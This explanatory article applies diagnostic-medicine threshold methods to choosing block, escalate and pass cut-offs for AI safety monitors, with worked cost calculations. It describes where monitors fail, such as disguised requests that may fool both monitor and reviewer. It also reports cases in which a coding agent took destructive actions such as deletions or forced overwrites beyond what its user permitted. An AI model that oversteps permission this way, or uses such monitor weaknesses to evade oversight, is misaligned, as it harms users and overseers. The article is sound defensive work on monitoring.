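# Setting block, escalate and pass cut-offs for AI safety monitors with methods from diagnostic medicine

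## What a safety monitor's score means and why it needs two cut-offs

An AI safety monitor automatically scores an AI model's traffic for how likely it is to be harmful. The traffic can be users' prompts, the model's replies, or the actions of an agent, which is a model that runs commands, edits files or calls other software on a user's behalf. Each thing the monitor scores is an *item*, and the calculations treat each item as either harmful or benign. Somebody then has to decide which scores lead the system to block an item, let it through, or hold it for a second judgement. Doctors face much the same task when they have to make a decision about a patient based on a number from a blood test. Diagnostic medicine has decades of work on this task, including the practice of setting two cut-offs and treating results between them as unclear.

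### What today's monitors output

The monitors that need the least computation are *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe reduces a whole prompt to one number, and the system acts when that number exceeds a threshold. Gemini has to compute the activations anyway to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI developer Anthropic that averages a probe's score with that of a separately trained classifier.

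A general-purpose language model can also serve as a monitor when prompted to say whether an item is harmful. Kramár and colleagues read the verdict directly from the model's reply, which gives a decision but no score. The first check in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also gives only a decision, with a model answering yes or no to each risky action of a coding agent. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, obtained a score from such a model. They gave it two possible continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converted their relative likelihoods into a probability.

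*Guard models* are language models trained further only for safety classification. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark, compares 18 of them. They return text labels such as "safe" or "unsafe", and one, Octopus, also returns a numerical score. The distinction between guard models and prompted models is becoming less clear. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reasons from whatever written policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better.

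For setting cut-offs, the form of a monitor's output matters more than the kind of model. If the monitor outputs only a label, its cut-off was fixed in training and the operator cannot move it. To set two cut-offs, the operator needs a monitor that outputs a numeric score.

### Block, escalate, pass

The system passes items that score below the *lower cut-off*, blocks items that score above the *upper cut-off*, and escalates those in between to a *reviewer*. The scores between the two cut-offs form the *indeterminate zone*, which medical papers also call a grey zone.

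The reviewer may be a second model, the user or a member of staff. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's result when its score is extreme and send everything between two thresholds to a larger language model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blocked action in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can end with the agent asking the user for approval, and the program returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations went to its safety and security teams for review. Many of those conversations came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

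### The basic measures, on one table

*On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (Feinstein, 1975) explained the standard measures with an invented test on 50 patients with a condition and 100 without it. Here are the same counts with items in place of patients.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Cleared | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

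*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, 45 of 50 or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of benign items that it clears, 90 of 100 or 90%. Both are calculated within the table's columns, which group items by whether they are actually harmful. An operator looking at a flag doesn't yet know whether the item is harmful, so they need the rows, which group items by the monitor's decision. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 45 of 55 or 82%, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared items that are benign, 90 of 95 or 95%.

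Predictive values depend on how common the condition is among the items tested. Feinstein kept sensitivity and specificity at 90% but changed the groups to 20 patients with the condition and 200 without. The positive predictive value fell to 47%.

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times more probable that result is for a harmful item than for a benign one. For a flag it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, and for a clearance it is 10% divided by 90%, or about 0.11. Multiplying the odds of harm before scoring by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the result. In the table, the odds before scoring are 50 to 100, or 0.5, so the odds after a flag are 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which is the 45 to 10 in the top row. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

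All of this assumes one fixed cut-off. If the monitor gives a score, each possible cut-off produces its own table, and the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots each table's sensitivity against its false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. The table above is one point on such a curve, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect separation.

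A monitor can have a high area under the ROC curve and still miss many cases at a cut-off that raises few false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe had an average area above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe found only about 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a cut-off that flagged 1% of the low-stakes ones.

*Calibration* is a separate property. A monitor that outputs probabilities is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the items it scores at 30% turn out to be harmful. Someone who assigned 82% to every flagged item in the table and 5% to every cleared one would be well calibrated on those 150 items but badly miscalibrated on Feinstein's second group. The ROC curve cannot show miscalibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so they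 identified uncertain cases by closeness to the median score instead of to 0.5.

### A running example

All the calculations below use the same invented monitor. It scores 100,000 items a day, of which 100 are harmful. Scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for benign items and mean 3 for harmful ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for both. Passing a harmful item costs 1,000 units, blocking a benign one costs 10, and a review costs 1. The reviewer catches 80% of the harmful items it sees and clears 95% of the benign ones, regardless of score.

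The area under the ROC curve is about 0.98. At a false positive rate of 1%, this monitor catches 75% of harmful items, so it is much stronger than the probe, which catches 43%, although the two tasks differ. Real scores will rarely follow normal distributions this closely.

Dividing the height of the harmful curve at score x by the height of the benign curve gives the likelihood ratio:

exp(−(x − 3)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(3x − 4.5)

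At a score of 1.5 the two curves cross and the ratio is 1. Each further point multiplies the ratio by about 20, so a score of 3 is 90 times as probable for a harmful item as for a benign one. But benign items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the odds of harm at a score of 3 are 90 to 999, and only about 8% of the items with that score are harmful. The probability of harm doesn't reach one half until a score of about 3.8, well above the 1.5 at which the monitor adds no information.

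Now suppose the operator may only block or pass.

| Single cut-off | Harmful items blocked, of 100 | Benign items blocked, of 99,900 | Share of blocked items that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 99 | about 25,100 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 93 | 6,674 | 1.4% |
| 2.33 | 75 | 989 | 7% |
| 3 | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 83% |

No cut-off in the table keeps both kinds of error low. The one that stops nearly all harm also blocks a quarter of legitimate traffic, and the one that rarely blocks a legitimate user lets 84 harmful items through. Because the score distributions of harmful and legitimate items overlap, moving the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other. Landsheer (2018) notes in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* that tests without any overlap are extremely rare in medicine too.

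With two cut-offs, the operator can send items with intermediate scores to a reviewer. Suppose the cut-offs are 1.5 and 4, chosen only for illustration because the right values depend on the costs. The system blocks items scoring above 4 (16 harmful and 3 benign) and escalates those scoring between 1.5 and 4 (77 harmful and 6,671 benign). After review, it has blocked 78 harmful items and 337 benign ones in total. A single cut-off that blocked 78 harmful items would also block about 1,270 benign ones. However, using two cut-offs requires 6,748 reviews a day, and the reviewer lets through 15 harmful items that a single cut-off at 1.5 would have blocked.

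### How medicine came to three zones

The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947, in studies of how much radiologists disagreed. The fourfold table came with them, and for decades researchers forced every result into it as positive or negative. Feinstein objected in 1975 that diagnostic tests often give a "maybe", and that the evaluation of a test then depends on how the analyst handles those results.

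In Feinstein's example, nurses at a clinic judged children's fever by touch before it was measured with a thermometer. Both the touch and the thermometer readings were graded as none, minor or major. Touch had a sensitivity of 58% if any fever counted as positive, and 41% if only major fever did. In a third version, only major fever counted, and children who felt mildly feverish were sent on to the thermometer and left out of the calculation. Sensitivity rose to 83%, but the calculation now excluded 19 of the 37 children with major fever. A monitor's accuracy "on the cases it decided" can be inflated in the same way, because it leaves out the cases the monitor escalated.

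Pauker and Kassirer gave the idea of two cut-offs a definite form in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derived two probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. These actions correspond closely to pass, escalate and block. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987), by Simel and colleagues, proposed that studies report six cells instead of four, with a row for results that are neither positive nor negative. Feinstein argued in 1990 that binary models did not fit the three-zone decisions that clinicians make. Landsheer credits both with early proposals for a third row. Coste and Pouchot presented a method for constructing the middle zone in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (2003).

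Fanshawe and Vazquez-Montes note in *How to reduce diagnostic error* that many tests still report only positive or negative, as if the result were definitive. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) used reviews covering 1,156 studies of test accuracy and found that only 35% of the studies properly reported their unclear results.

They also give the example of a bladder cancer scan that gave an unclear result in 15% of patients. When those patients are excluded, the scan has a specificity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%. When they are counted as positive, since they would need a further examination anyway, the figures drop to 83% and 58%. Evaluations of AI monitors can have the same flaw. McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous conversations from both their training and test data, which probably makes every monitor in their comparison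 look better than it would on real traffic.

### Why a result can be unclear

An item can score between the two cut-offs because harmful and benign items both produce scores in that range. Such a result is valid. Shinkins and colleagues note that repeating the test should give the same answer, apart from random error, so repeating it wastes money. Different evidence helps, such as a second model that reads the whole conversation or a person who can look at the account's history.

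Measurement noise is a separate problem. Landsheer explains that a second measurement always deviates a little from the first, so a score close to a cut-off can easily land on the other side when the test is repeated. The remedy is to measure again and average, but this only helps if the monitor's score varies between runs. A probe run twice on the same activations returns the same number, and McKenzie and colleagues' prompted monitors were also fully deterministic. A model that writes out randomly sampled reasoning before its verdict can change its verdict between runs, and scoring the item several times may settle the verdict for less money than a human review.

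Sometimes the measurement fails altogether, as with a contaminated urine sample or, for a monitor, a truncated transcript. Simel and colleagues call such results uninterpretable, and the natural response is to repeat the test. Shinkins and colleagues warn that the failure may itself be informative. In one study of heart scans, for example, calcium deposits on the valve affected whether doctors could read the image. Similarly, an operator should not assume that unreadable items are as harmless as the rest, since someone may have made them unreadable on purpose.

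The remaining source of doubt is that people may disagree about whether an item is harmful even when they know everything about it. These medical schemes have no counterpart to this, because they treat every patient as either having the disease or not. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", that seems designed for such disagreement. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on the application in which it is judged. The operator can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe.

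The team's method for assigning the label only partly fits that definition. They split the training data in two and trained two models on each half, adjusting the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and items on which the two models disagreed were labelled "controversial". This procedure finds items near a classifier's boundary. Because of the overlap problem, these will include plainly harmful or plainly benign items that the models could not classify reliably, as well as items that are open to real dispute.

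The report nevertheless gives good evidence that disputes over policy are real and large. It scores the model by F1, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is high only if both are. On prompts from the public test set Aegis, the largest version of the model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another public test set, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line in different places, and no improvement in the model could satisfy both. *PGuard* (2026), which compares a newer monitor with Qwen3Guard, uses strict mode throughout and so merges the middle label into one of the other two.

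A second model only adds another opinion on a disputed item, so the operator has to settle the question in a written policy or pass it to someone with the authority to answer it. In Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, that person was the user. The company's monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but had misjudged whether the user's earlier words amounted to permission. Only the user knows whether "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, covers a forced overwrite.

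## Deriving the two cut-offs from the costs of errors and reviews

The cut-offs of 1.5 and 4 in the running example were arbitrary. Pauker and Kassirer showed how to calculate such values from the costs of the two kinds of error and the cost of a further test. Their 1975 paper dealt with a doctor who must decide whether to treat when no further test is available, and their 1980 paper added the option of a test.

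### Block or pass, with no reviewer

The 1975 model needs two quantities. C is the cost of treating a patient who does not have the disease, for example through side effects. B is the benefit of treating a patient who does have it, compared with leaving them untreated. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

C / (C + B)

C and B must be in the same unit, such as money or years of life. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. For a safe treatment that works well, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, the threshold may be below 10%, according to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a book chapter that teaches the method.

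With a monitor, blocking takes the place of treatment. Blocking a benign item costs F, and blocking a harmful one saves M, the cost of a miss. If an item has probability p of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The two costs are equal when p = F / (F + M), the *threshold probability*. In the running example F is 10 and M is 1,000, so the threshold probability is 10/1,010, or about 1%. An operator without a reviewer should block even an item that is 98% likely to be benign, because one miss costs as much as 100 false blocks.

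### Adding the reviewer

The test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* corresponds to the review of an escalated item. The monitor runs before that review, and its score corresponds to the doctor's estimate, before testing, of the probability of disease.

Let r be the cost of a review, s the reviewer's sensitivity and c the reviewer's specificity. The operator blocks what the reviewer judges harmful and passes the rest.

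| Action | Cost if the item is harmful | Cost if it is benign | Expected cost at probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | M | 0 | pM |
| Escalate | r + (1 − s)M | r + (1 − c)F | r + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)F |
| Block | 0 | F | (1 − p)F |

The lower threshold is the probability at which passing and escalating cost the same:

pM = r + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)F

Subtracting p(1 − s)M from both sides leaves psM on the left. Moving the remaining terms in p to the left then gives

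p[sM + (1 − c)F] = r + (1 − c)F

lower threshold = [r + (1 − c)F] / [sM + (1 − c)F]

The upper threshold is the probability at which escalating and blocking cost the same:

(1 − p)F = r + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)F

Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − c)F from both sides leaves (1 − p)cF on the left, and solving for p gives

upper threshold = [cF − r] / [cF + (1 − s)M]

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the same algebra for doctors in different notation. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives the same thresholds by counting benefits instead of costs. In that paper, the cost of a test includes both its price and any harm to the patient. For a monitor, r should likewise include the user's wait and, if staff read private conversations, the intrusion.

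### The running example

With s at 0.8 and c at 0.95, the lower threshold is 1.5/800.5, or 0.19%, and the upper threshold is 8.5/209.5, or 4.1%. The expected costs at three probabilities show how the best action changes.

| Probability of harm | Pass | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.70 | 9.99 |
| 1% | 10.00 | 3.50 | 9.90 |
| 10% | 100.00 | 21.45 | 9.00 |

If the monitor outputs well-calibrated probabilities, the operator can use the two thresholds directly as cut-offs. Otherwise, the operator has to find the score that corresponds to each threshold. In the running example, the odds of harm at a score x are exp(3x − 4.5)/999. Setting these odds equal to the odds at each threshold gives a lower cut-off of 1.71 and an upper cut-off of 2.75. About 4,090 items a day score between the two cut-offs.

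The next table compares these cut-offs with the arbitrary ones and with the best single cut-off, a score of 2.27, where the probability of harm reaches 1%.

| Rule | Harmful items let through | Benign items blocked | Reviews | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 2.27 | 23 | 1,168 | 0 | 34,900 |
| Cut-offs at 1.5 and 4 | 22 | 337 | 6,748 | 32,300 |
| Cut-offs at 1.71 and 2.75 | 16 | 503 | 4,093 | 25,000 |

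The calculated cut-offs let through fewer harmful items than the arbitrary pair and need 40% fewer reviews, but they block more legitimate traffic. These results assume that the operator can get as many reviews as it wants at a cost of 1 unit each, which isn't possible with a team that works fixed hours.

### Why an imperfect reviewer lowers the upper threshold so far

For a perfect reviewer, s and c both equal 1, so the lower threshold is r/M, or 0.1%, and the upper threshold is (F − r)/F, or 90%. Machine-learning researchers know this case as a form of Chow's rule. Replacing the perfect reviewer with one who catches 80% of harmful items barely changes the lower threshold but reduces the upper one from 90% to 4.1%.

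Blocking an item never lets harm through, but escalating it sometimes does. If an item near the upper threshold is benign, escalating it instead of blocking it saves 8.5 units on average, because the reviewer has a 95% chance of avoiding a false block, which costs 10, and the review costs 1. If the item is harmful, escalating it costs 201 units on average, because the reviewer has a 20% chance of releasing it and the review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, the saving would be 9 and the loss only 1.

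The upper threshold falls almost entirely because the reviewer misses harmful items. If a reviewer caught every harmful item but cleared only 95% of benign ones, the threshold would still be 89%. If the reviewer cleared the same share of benign items but caught 99% of harmful ones, the threshold would be 44%. If they caught 95%, it would be 14%.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain the same effect through what the doctor would believe after the test. Testing only makes sense if the result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. Suppose that an item is 10% likely to be harmful and the reviewer clears it. Someone who releases a fifth of harmful items and 95% of benign ones gives a clearance with a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, so the probability of harm falls only to 2.3%. That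 is still above the 1% at which the operator should block. Since the operator should block the item whatever the reviewer decides, the review is a waste of money.

Both formulas treat the reviewer's accuracy as the same at every score. Böttcher and Felder similarly assume that the errors in a sequence of medical tests are independent given the patient's true condition, but acknowledge that real results may be correlated. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that researchers seldom check this assumption. Disguised requests that fool the monitor may well also fool a reviewer who reads the same text. If this reviewer caught only half of the harmful items near the lower cut-off, the lower threshold would rise from 0.19% to 0.30%.

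### When there should be no zone

If reviews are expensive or inaccurate, the lower threshold can rise above the upper one, and then no item is worth escalating. The condition follows from looking at the threshold probability without a reviewer, F/(F + M). Passing and blocking cost the same there, so a second opinion is worth most at that point, as Böttcher and Felder show. If escalating doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. Comparing the expected costs at that probability shows that a zone exists only if

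r < (s + c − 1) × FM / (F + M)

The term s + c − 1 is *Youden's index*, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that is no better than chance. In the running example it is 0.75 and FM/(F + M) is 9.9, so the escalate zone exists only if a review costs less than 7.43 units. At that cost, both thresholds equal 1% and the zone vanishes, so the operator should go back to a single cut-off.

FM/(F + M) is always smaller than F, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the false block it might prevent, however much a miss would cost. When a miss costs far more than a false block, blocking doubtful items can be better than paying for an expensive review of each one. If a false block only means that a user has to rephrase a prompt, F may be too small to justify a human reviewer, though a second model might still be cheap enough. The case for human review is stronger where a false block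 ruins hours of an agent's work or closes a customer's account.

### Putting numbers on the costs

The thresholds depend on the ratios between the costs, so the unit doesn't matter. An operator can set F to 1 and ask how many legitimate items they would block to stop one harmful item. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a medical version of this question, in which a patient with chronic pancreatitis valued 20 years of life in pain the same as 12 years without it. This let his doctors compare pain and the risk of death during surgery on one scale.

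A cost can also be built up from its parts. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, calculated the burden of untreated malaria as the chance of dying from it multiplied by a value for a life, and calculated the burden of treatment the same way. For a monitor, M could be the chance that a passed harmful item leads to damage, multiplied by the size of the damage. If one in 10,000 such items leads to a loss of 10 million units, M is 1,000.

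An operator who is vague about what "harmful" means can easily get this calculation wrong. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) call this mistake double counting in *The threshold model revisited*. Doctors make it when they define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, and then use the risk of that outcome both as the probability of disease and as part of its cost. If a monitor's p is the probability that a request breaks the rules, M should be the average damage from all such requests, including the many that cause no damage. If p is already the probability that damage will follow, M should be the full damage.

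Djulbegovic and colleagues also multiply the harm of the disease by the share that treatment prevents. Blocking, too, prevents only some of the harm, since a determined user can rephrase the request or try another company's model. If a block prevents only half of the expected damage, M in the running example should be 500, and the threshold without a reviewer rises from 1% to 2%.

### What people's decisions imply

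Researchers can infer thresholds from the choices people make when shown sample cases, without asking them for costs. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, did this with 200 clinicians in the United States and Switzerland. They wrote short descriptions of patients, randomly varied the probability of disease, and asked whether the clinician would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. An operator could run the same exercise with staff, asking them whether they would pass, escalate or block each case.

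The American doctors began testing for influenza at a probability of 4.5% and the Swiss doctors at 32%. For a suspected heart attack or a related emergency, the Americans began treating without further tests at 76% and the Swiss at 58%. Both groups had a wider testing zone for heart attacks than for influenza, which makes sense because mistakes about heart attacks are more serious. The method is sensitive to wording, and the descriptions of two other conditions, deep vein thrombosis and urinary tract infection, produced results that the researchers found hard to interpret.

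Observed thresholds can also be far from calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed tuberculosis studies in which health workers gave a treatment threshold by intuition and estimated the quantities needed to calculate one. The average intuitive threshold was 52.5% in Rwanda and 25% in a study of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, while most of the calculated thresholds were between 2% and 6%. A threshold of 52.5% implies that treating a healthy person is slightly worse than leaving a tuberculosis patient untreated, whereas 2.7% implies that leaving the patient untreated is 36 times as bad as treating a healthy person.

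The workers' estimates of the risks led to much the same threshold as figures from the literature, so de Rooij and colleagues think the gap arises when people combine the risks into a decision. One likely cause is that doctors feel worse about harm they inflict than about harm they fail to prevent. In the Rwandan study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. An operator has to judge whether to include such feelings when setting a threshold or correct for them. Staff who run monitors may instead feel worse about missed attacks than about wrongly blocked requests, since missed attacks are more likely to make the news.

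### Severe and irreversible harm

A monitor may screen for anything from spam to help with biological weapons, and one value of M cannot fit both. The operator can sort harms into tiers and calculate thresholds for each. Only M changes in this table.

| Cost of a miss | Lower threshold | Threshold without a reviewer | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | 9.1% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 0.99% | 4.1% |
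| 10,000 | 0.019% | 0.10% | 0.42% |
| 100,000 | 0.0019% | 0.010% | 0.042% |

Doctors make similar adjustments. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study by Boyles that used invented cases of patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. Doctors' decisions implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for stable hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, but only 3.4% for unstable ones, because a missed diagnosis would be much more dangerous for them.

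If M were 100,000 and the traffic in the running example stayed the same, the operator would have to block about 11,200 legitimate items a day and review another 31,800. But the most severe harms are usually much rarer than one item in 1,000, and this rarity raises the cut-offs again. A harm that is a hundred times as costly and a hundred times as rare has almost exactly the same cut-offs as the original example, 1.71 and 2.75.

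Some people reject this arithmetic for the worst harms. Minimising average cost treats one miss that costs a million as equivalent to 1,000 misses that cost 1,000 each, even if the large one is irreversible. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) points out that Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 model requires both the benefit and the cost of treatment to be finite. It also notes that the underlying expected utility theory rests on disputed axioms. One is continuity, which roughly means that a small enough chance of even the worst outcome is worth taking for an ordinary gain.

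Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people accept the theory more readily for decisions about populations than about individuals. A monitor that scores 100,000 items a day resembles a health programme because its cut-offs apply to a population. The average is a good guide to what will happen with common harms, but a poor guide to a disaster that might happen once in ten years or never.

An operator who will not assign a cost to such a disaster can set a limit instead, for instance by blocking any item with more than a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to it. With F at 10, this limit implies that a miss costs about 10 million. The limit may be easier to agree on than the cost, but it still determines how much legitimate use the operator blocks.

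### The objection that these costs are guesses

Nobody can look up the cost of missing a cyberattack request, and putting an invented figure into a formula can make it look scientific. Gouvernet and colleagues concede that every method for expressing costs and benefits is open to criticism, and add that people are also poor at judging probabilities. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer addressed this problem with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion stays the same.

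In the running example, the cut-offs still work well when the estimated cost of a miss is moderately wrong. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 but the operator sets the cut-offs as if it cost 500 or 2,000. The daily cost rises 6% to 8%, from 25,000 to about 26,600 or 26,900. A tenfold error is serious. The daily cost is about 39,200 if the operator assumes 100 and about 50,800 if they assume 10,000, and both are worse than the best single cut-off. So the operator needs to get the order of magnitude right but doesn't need to settle whether a miss costs 900 or 1,100.

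An operator who declines to state the costs still acts on some ratio between them. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* states that the slope of the ROC curve at the best cut-off should equal the odds against disease multiplied by C/B. The slope at any cut-off is the likelihood ratio of that score, so the formula can also be used to find the cost ratio that a cut-off implies. In the running example, a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 90 and the odds against harm are 999 to 1. An operator who blocks everything above 3 and passes the rest is therefore treating a miss as 999/90, or about 11, times as bad as a false block. With a single cut-off at 4, the operator is treating a false block as nearly twice as bad as a miss, which few people would defend if they saw it stated.

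This also applies to conventions that seem neutral, such as choosing the cut-off that flags 1% of benign items. Here that cut-off implies a cost ratio of about 83. If harm were ten times rarer, the same cut-off would imply a ratio of about 830, even if everyone's judgement of the costs stayed the same.

Operators can also check whether two cut-offs are too far apart for any values of M, F and r to justify. Even if reviews were free, the odds of harm at the upper cut-off could be at most sc / [(1 − s)(1 − c)] times the odds at the lower one. For the reviewer in the running example, this limit is 76, which corresponds to a gap of 1.44 points of score. The arbitrary cut-offs of 1.5 and 4 are 2.5 points apart, which is too far for this reviewer.

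An explicit ratio gives people something definite to debate, even though none of this proves that 100 is right. They can discuss how many false blocks are worth one miss without knowing anything about the monitor's scores.

### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

A dispute over such a threshold followed the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company's automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

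The threshold approach can explain why a company might reasonably ban a user without reporting them. A wrongly banned user loses an account, while a wrongly reported user can face a police investigation. F is therefore much larger for a report, so the threshold for reporting should be higher, though how much higher is disputed.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to cover users who never mention a target, method or time, and that it would refer the same account today. The company also promised to reassess its automated detection thresholds periodically. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process, in which trained staff assess flagged conversations, pass the most worrying ones on for deeper investigation, and notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a phrase to which the policy does not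 attach a probability.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the failure was partly due to who made the decision, and a better threshold alone would not have fixed it.

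Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against lowering the threshold. He warns that a lower threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could lead to needless police investigations. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. One terrible miss cannot show that a threshold was wrong, since any rule that passes some items will sometimes pass a harmful one. The best cut-offs in the running example still pass 16 harmful items a day.

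There is little evidence about the new criteria. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. In one case that OpenAI cited as a success, Brazilian police arrested a man accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and a court has yet to decide. Working out the cost ratio that OpenAI's criteria imply would require knowing how often cases that only just qualify for referral turn out to be real threats.

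## Estimating how common harm is and adjusting the cut-offs to it

The thresholds of 0.19% and 4.1% depend only on the costs and the reviewer's accuracy. To convert them into scores, the operator also needs the prevalence, which the running example assumes is one harmful item in 1,000. With a real monitor, someone has to estimate the prevalence, and it may change from week to week.

### How the base rate changes what a flag means

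Take a monitor that flags 83% of harmful items and 0.4% of benign ones, the rates Anthropic reported for its Claude Code monitor.

| Harmful items per 100,000 | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 41,500 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The flag's likelihood ratio is 83/0.4, or about 208. By Bayes' theorem, odds of 1 to 999 before the flag become 0.21 after it, a probability of 17%. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become 0.021, a probability of 2%.

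*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the same pattern for a failure detector that wrongly flags 10% of successful agent runs. The share of its alerts that are correct drops from 25% when 5% of runs fail to 6% when 1% fail.

When harm is rare, reducing false positives raises the predictive value more than catching more harm does. In the row with 100 harmful items, perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 29%.

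### Moving the cut-offs in the running example

A change in prevalence leaves the two threshold probabilities where they are but changes the scores that correspond to them. If t is the odds of harm at a threshold, the matching score is

x = [4.5 + ln t + ln((1 − prevalence) / prevalence)] / 3

When prevalence rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the last logarithm falls by 2.31. Both cut-offs therefore fall by 2.31/3, or 0.77.

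| Harmful items a day | Best cut-offs | Reviews a day | Daily cost | Daily cost if the cut-offs stay at 1.71 and 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 and 3.52 | 640 | 5,000 | 10,700 |
| 100 | 1.71 and 2.75 | 4,090 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 and 1.98 | 15,000 | 92,500 | 168,200 |

An operator who misjudges prevalence by a factor of ten incurs about twice the losses of one who estimates it correctly. The number of reviews also changes sharply with prevalence, so a team that can keep up with normal traffic may be overwhelmed in a week of heavy attacks.

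The 3 in the formula is the distance between the average harmful score and the average benign score. If a weaker monitor's averages were only 2 points apart, its cut-offs would need to move by 1.15 for the same tenfold change, because its scores are less informative and the decision has to rely more on the base rate.

### Turning scores into probabilities

In the running example, a known formula gives the probability of harm at each score. The operator of a real monitor has to estimate that relationship from labelled items.

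*Logistic recalibration* assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score, and fits the line's intercept and slope. In the running example, the correct line has a slope of 3 and an intercept of −11.41. The method needs relatively few labels because it estimates only two numbers, but it gives inaccurate probabilities if the true relationship is curved.

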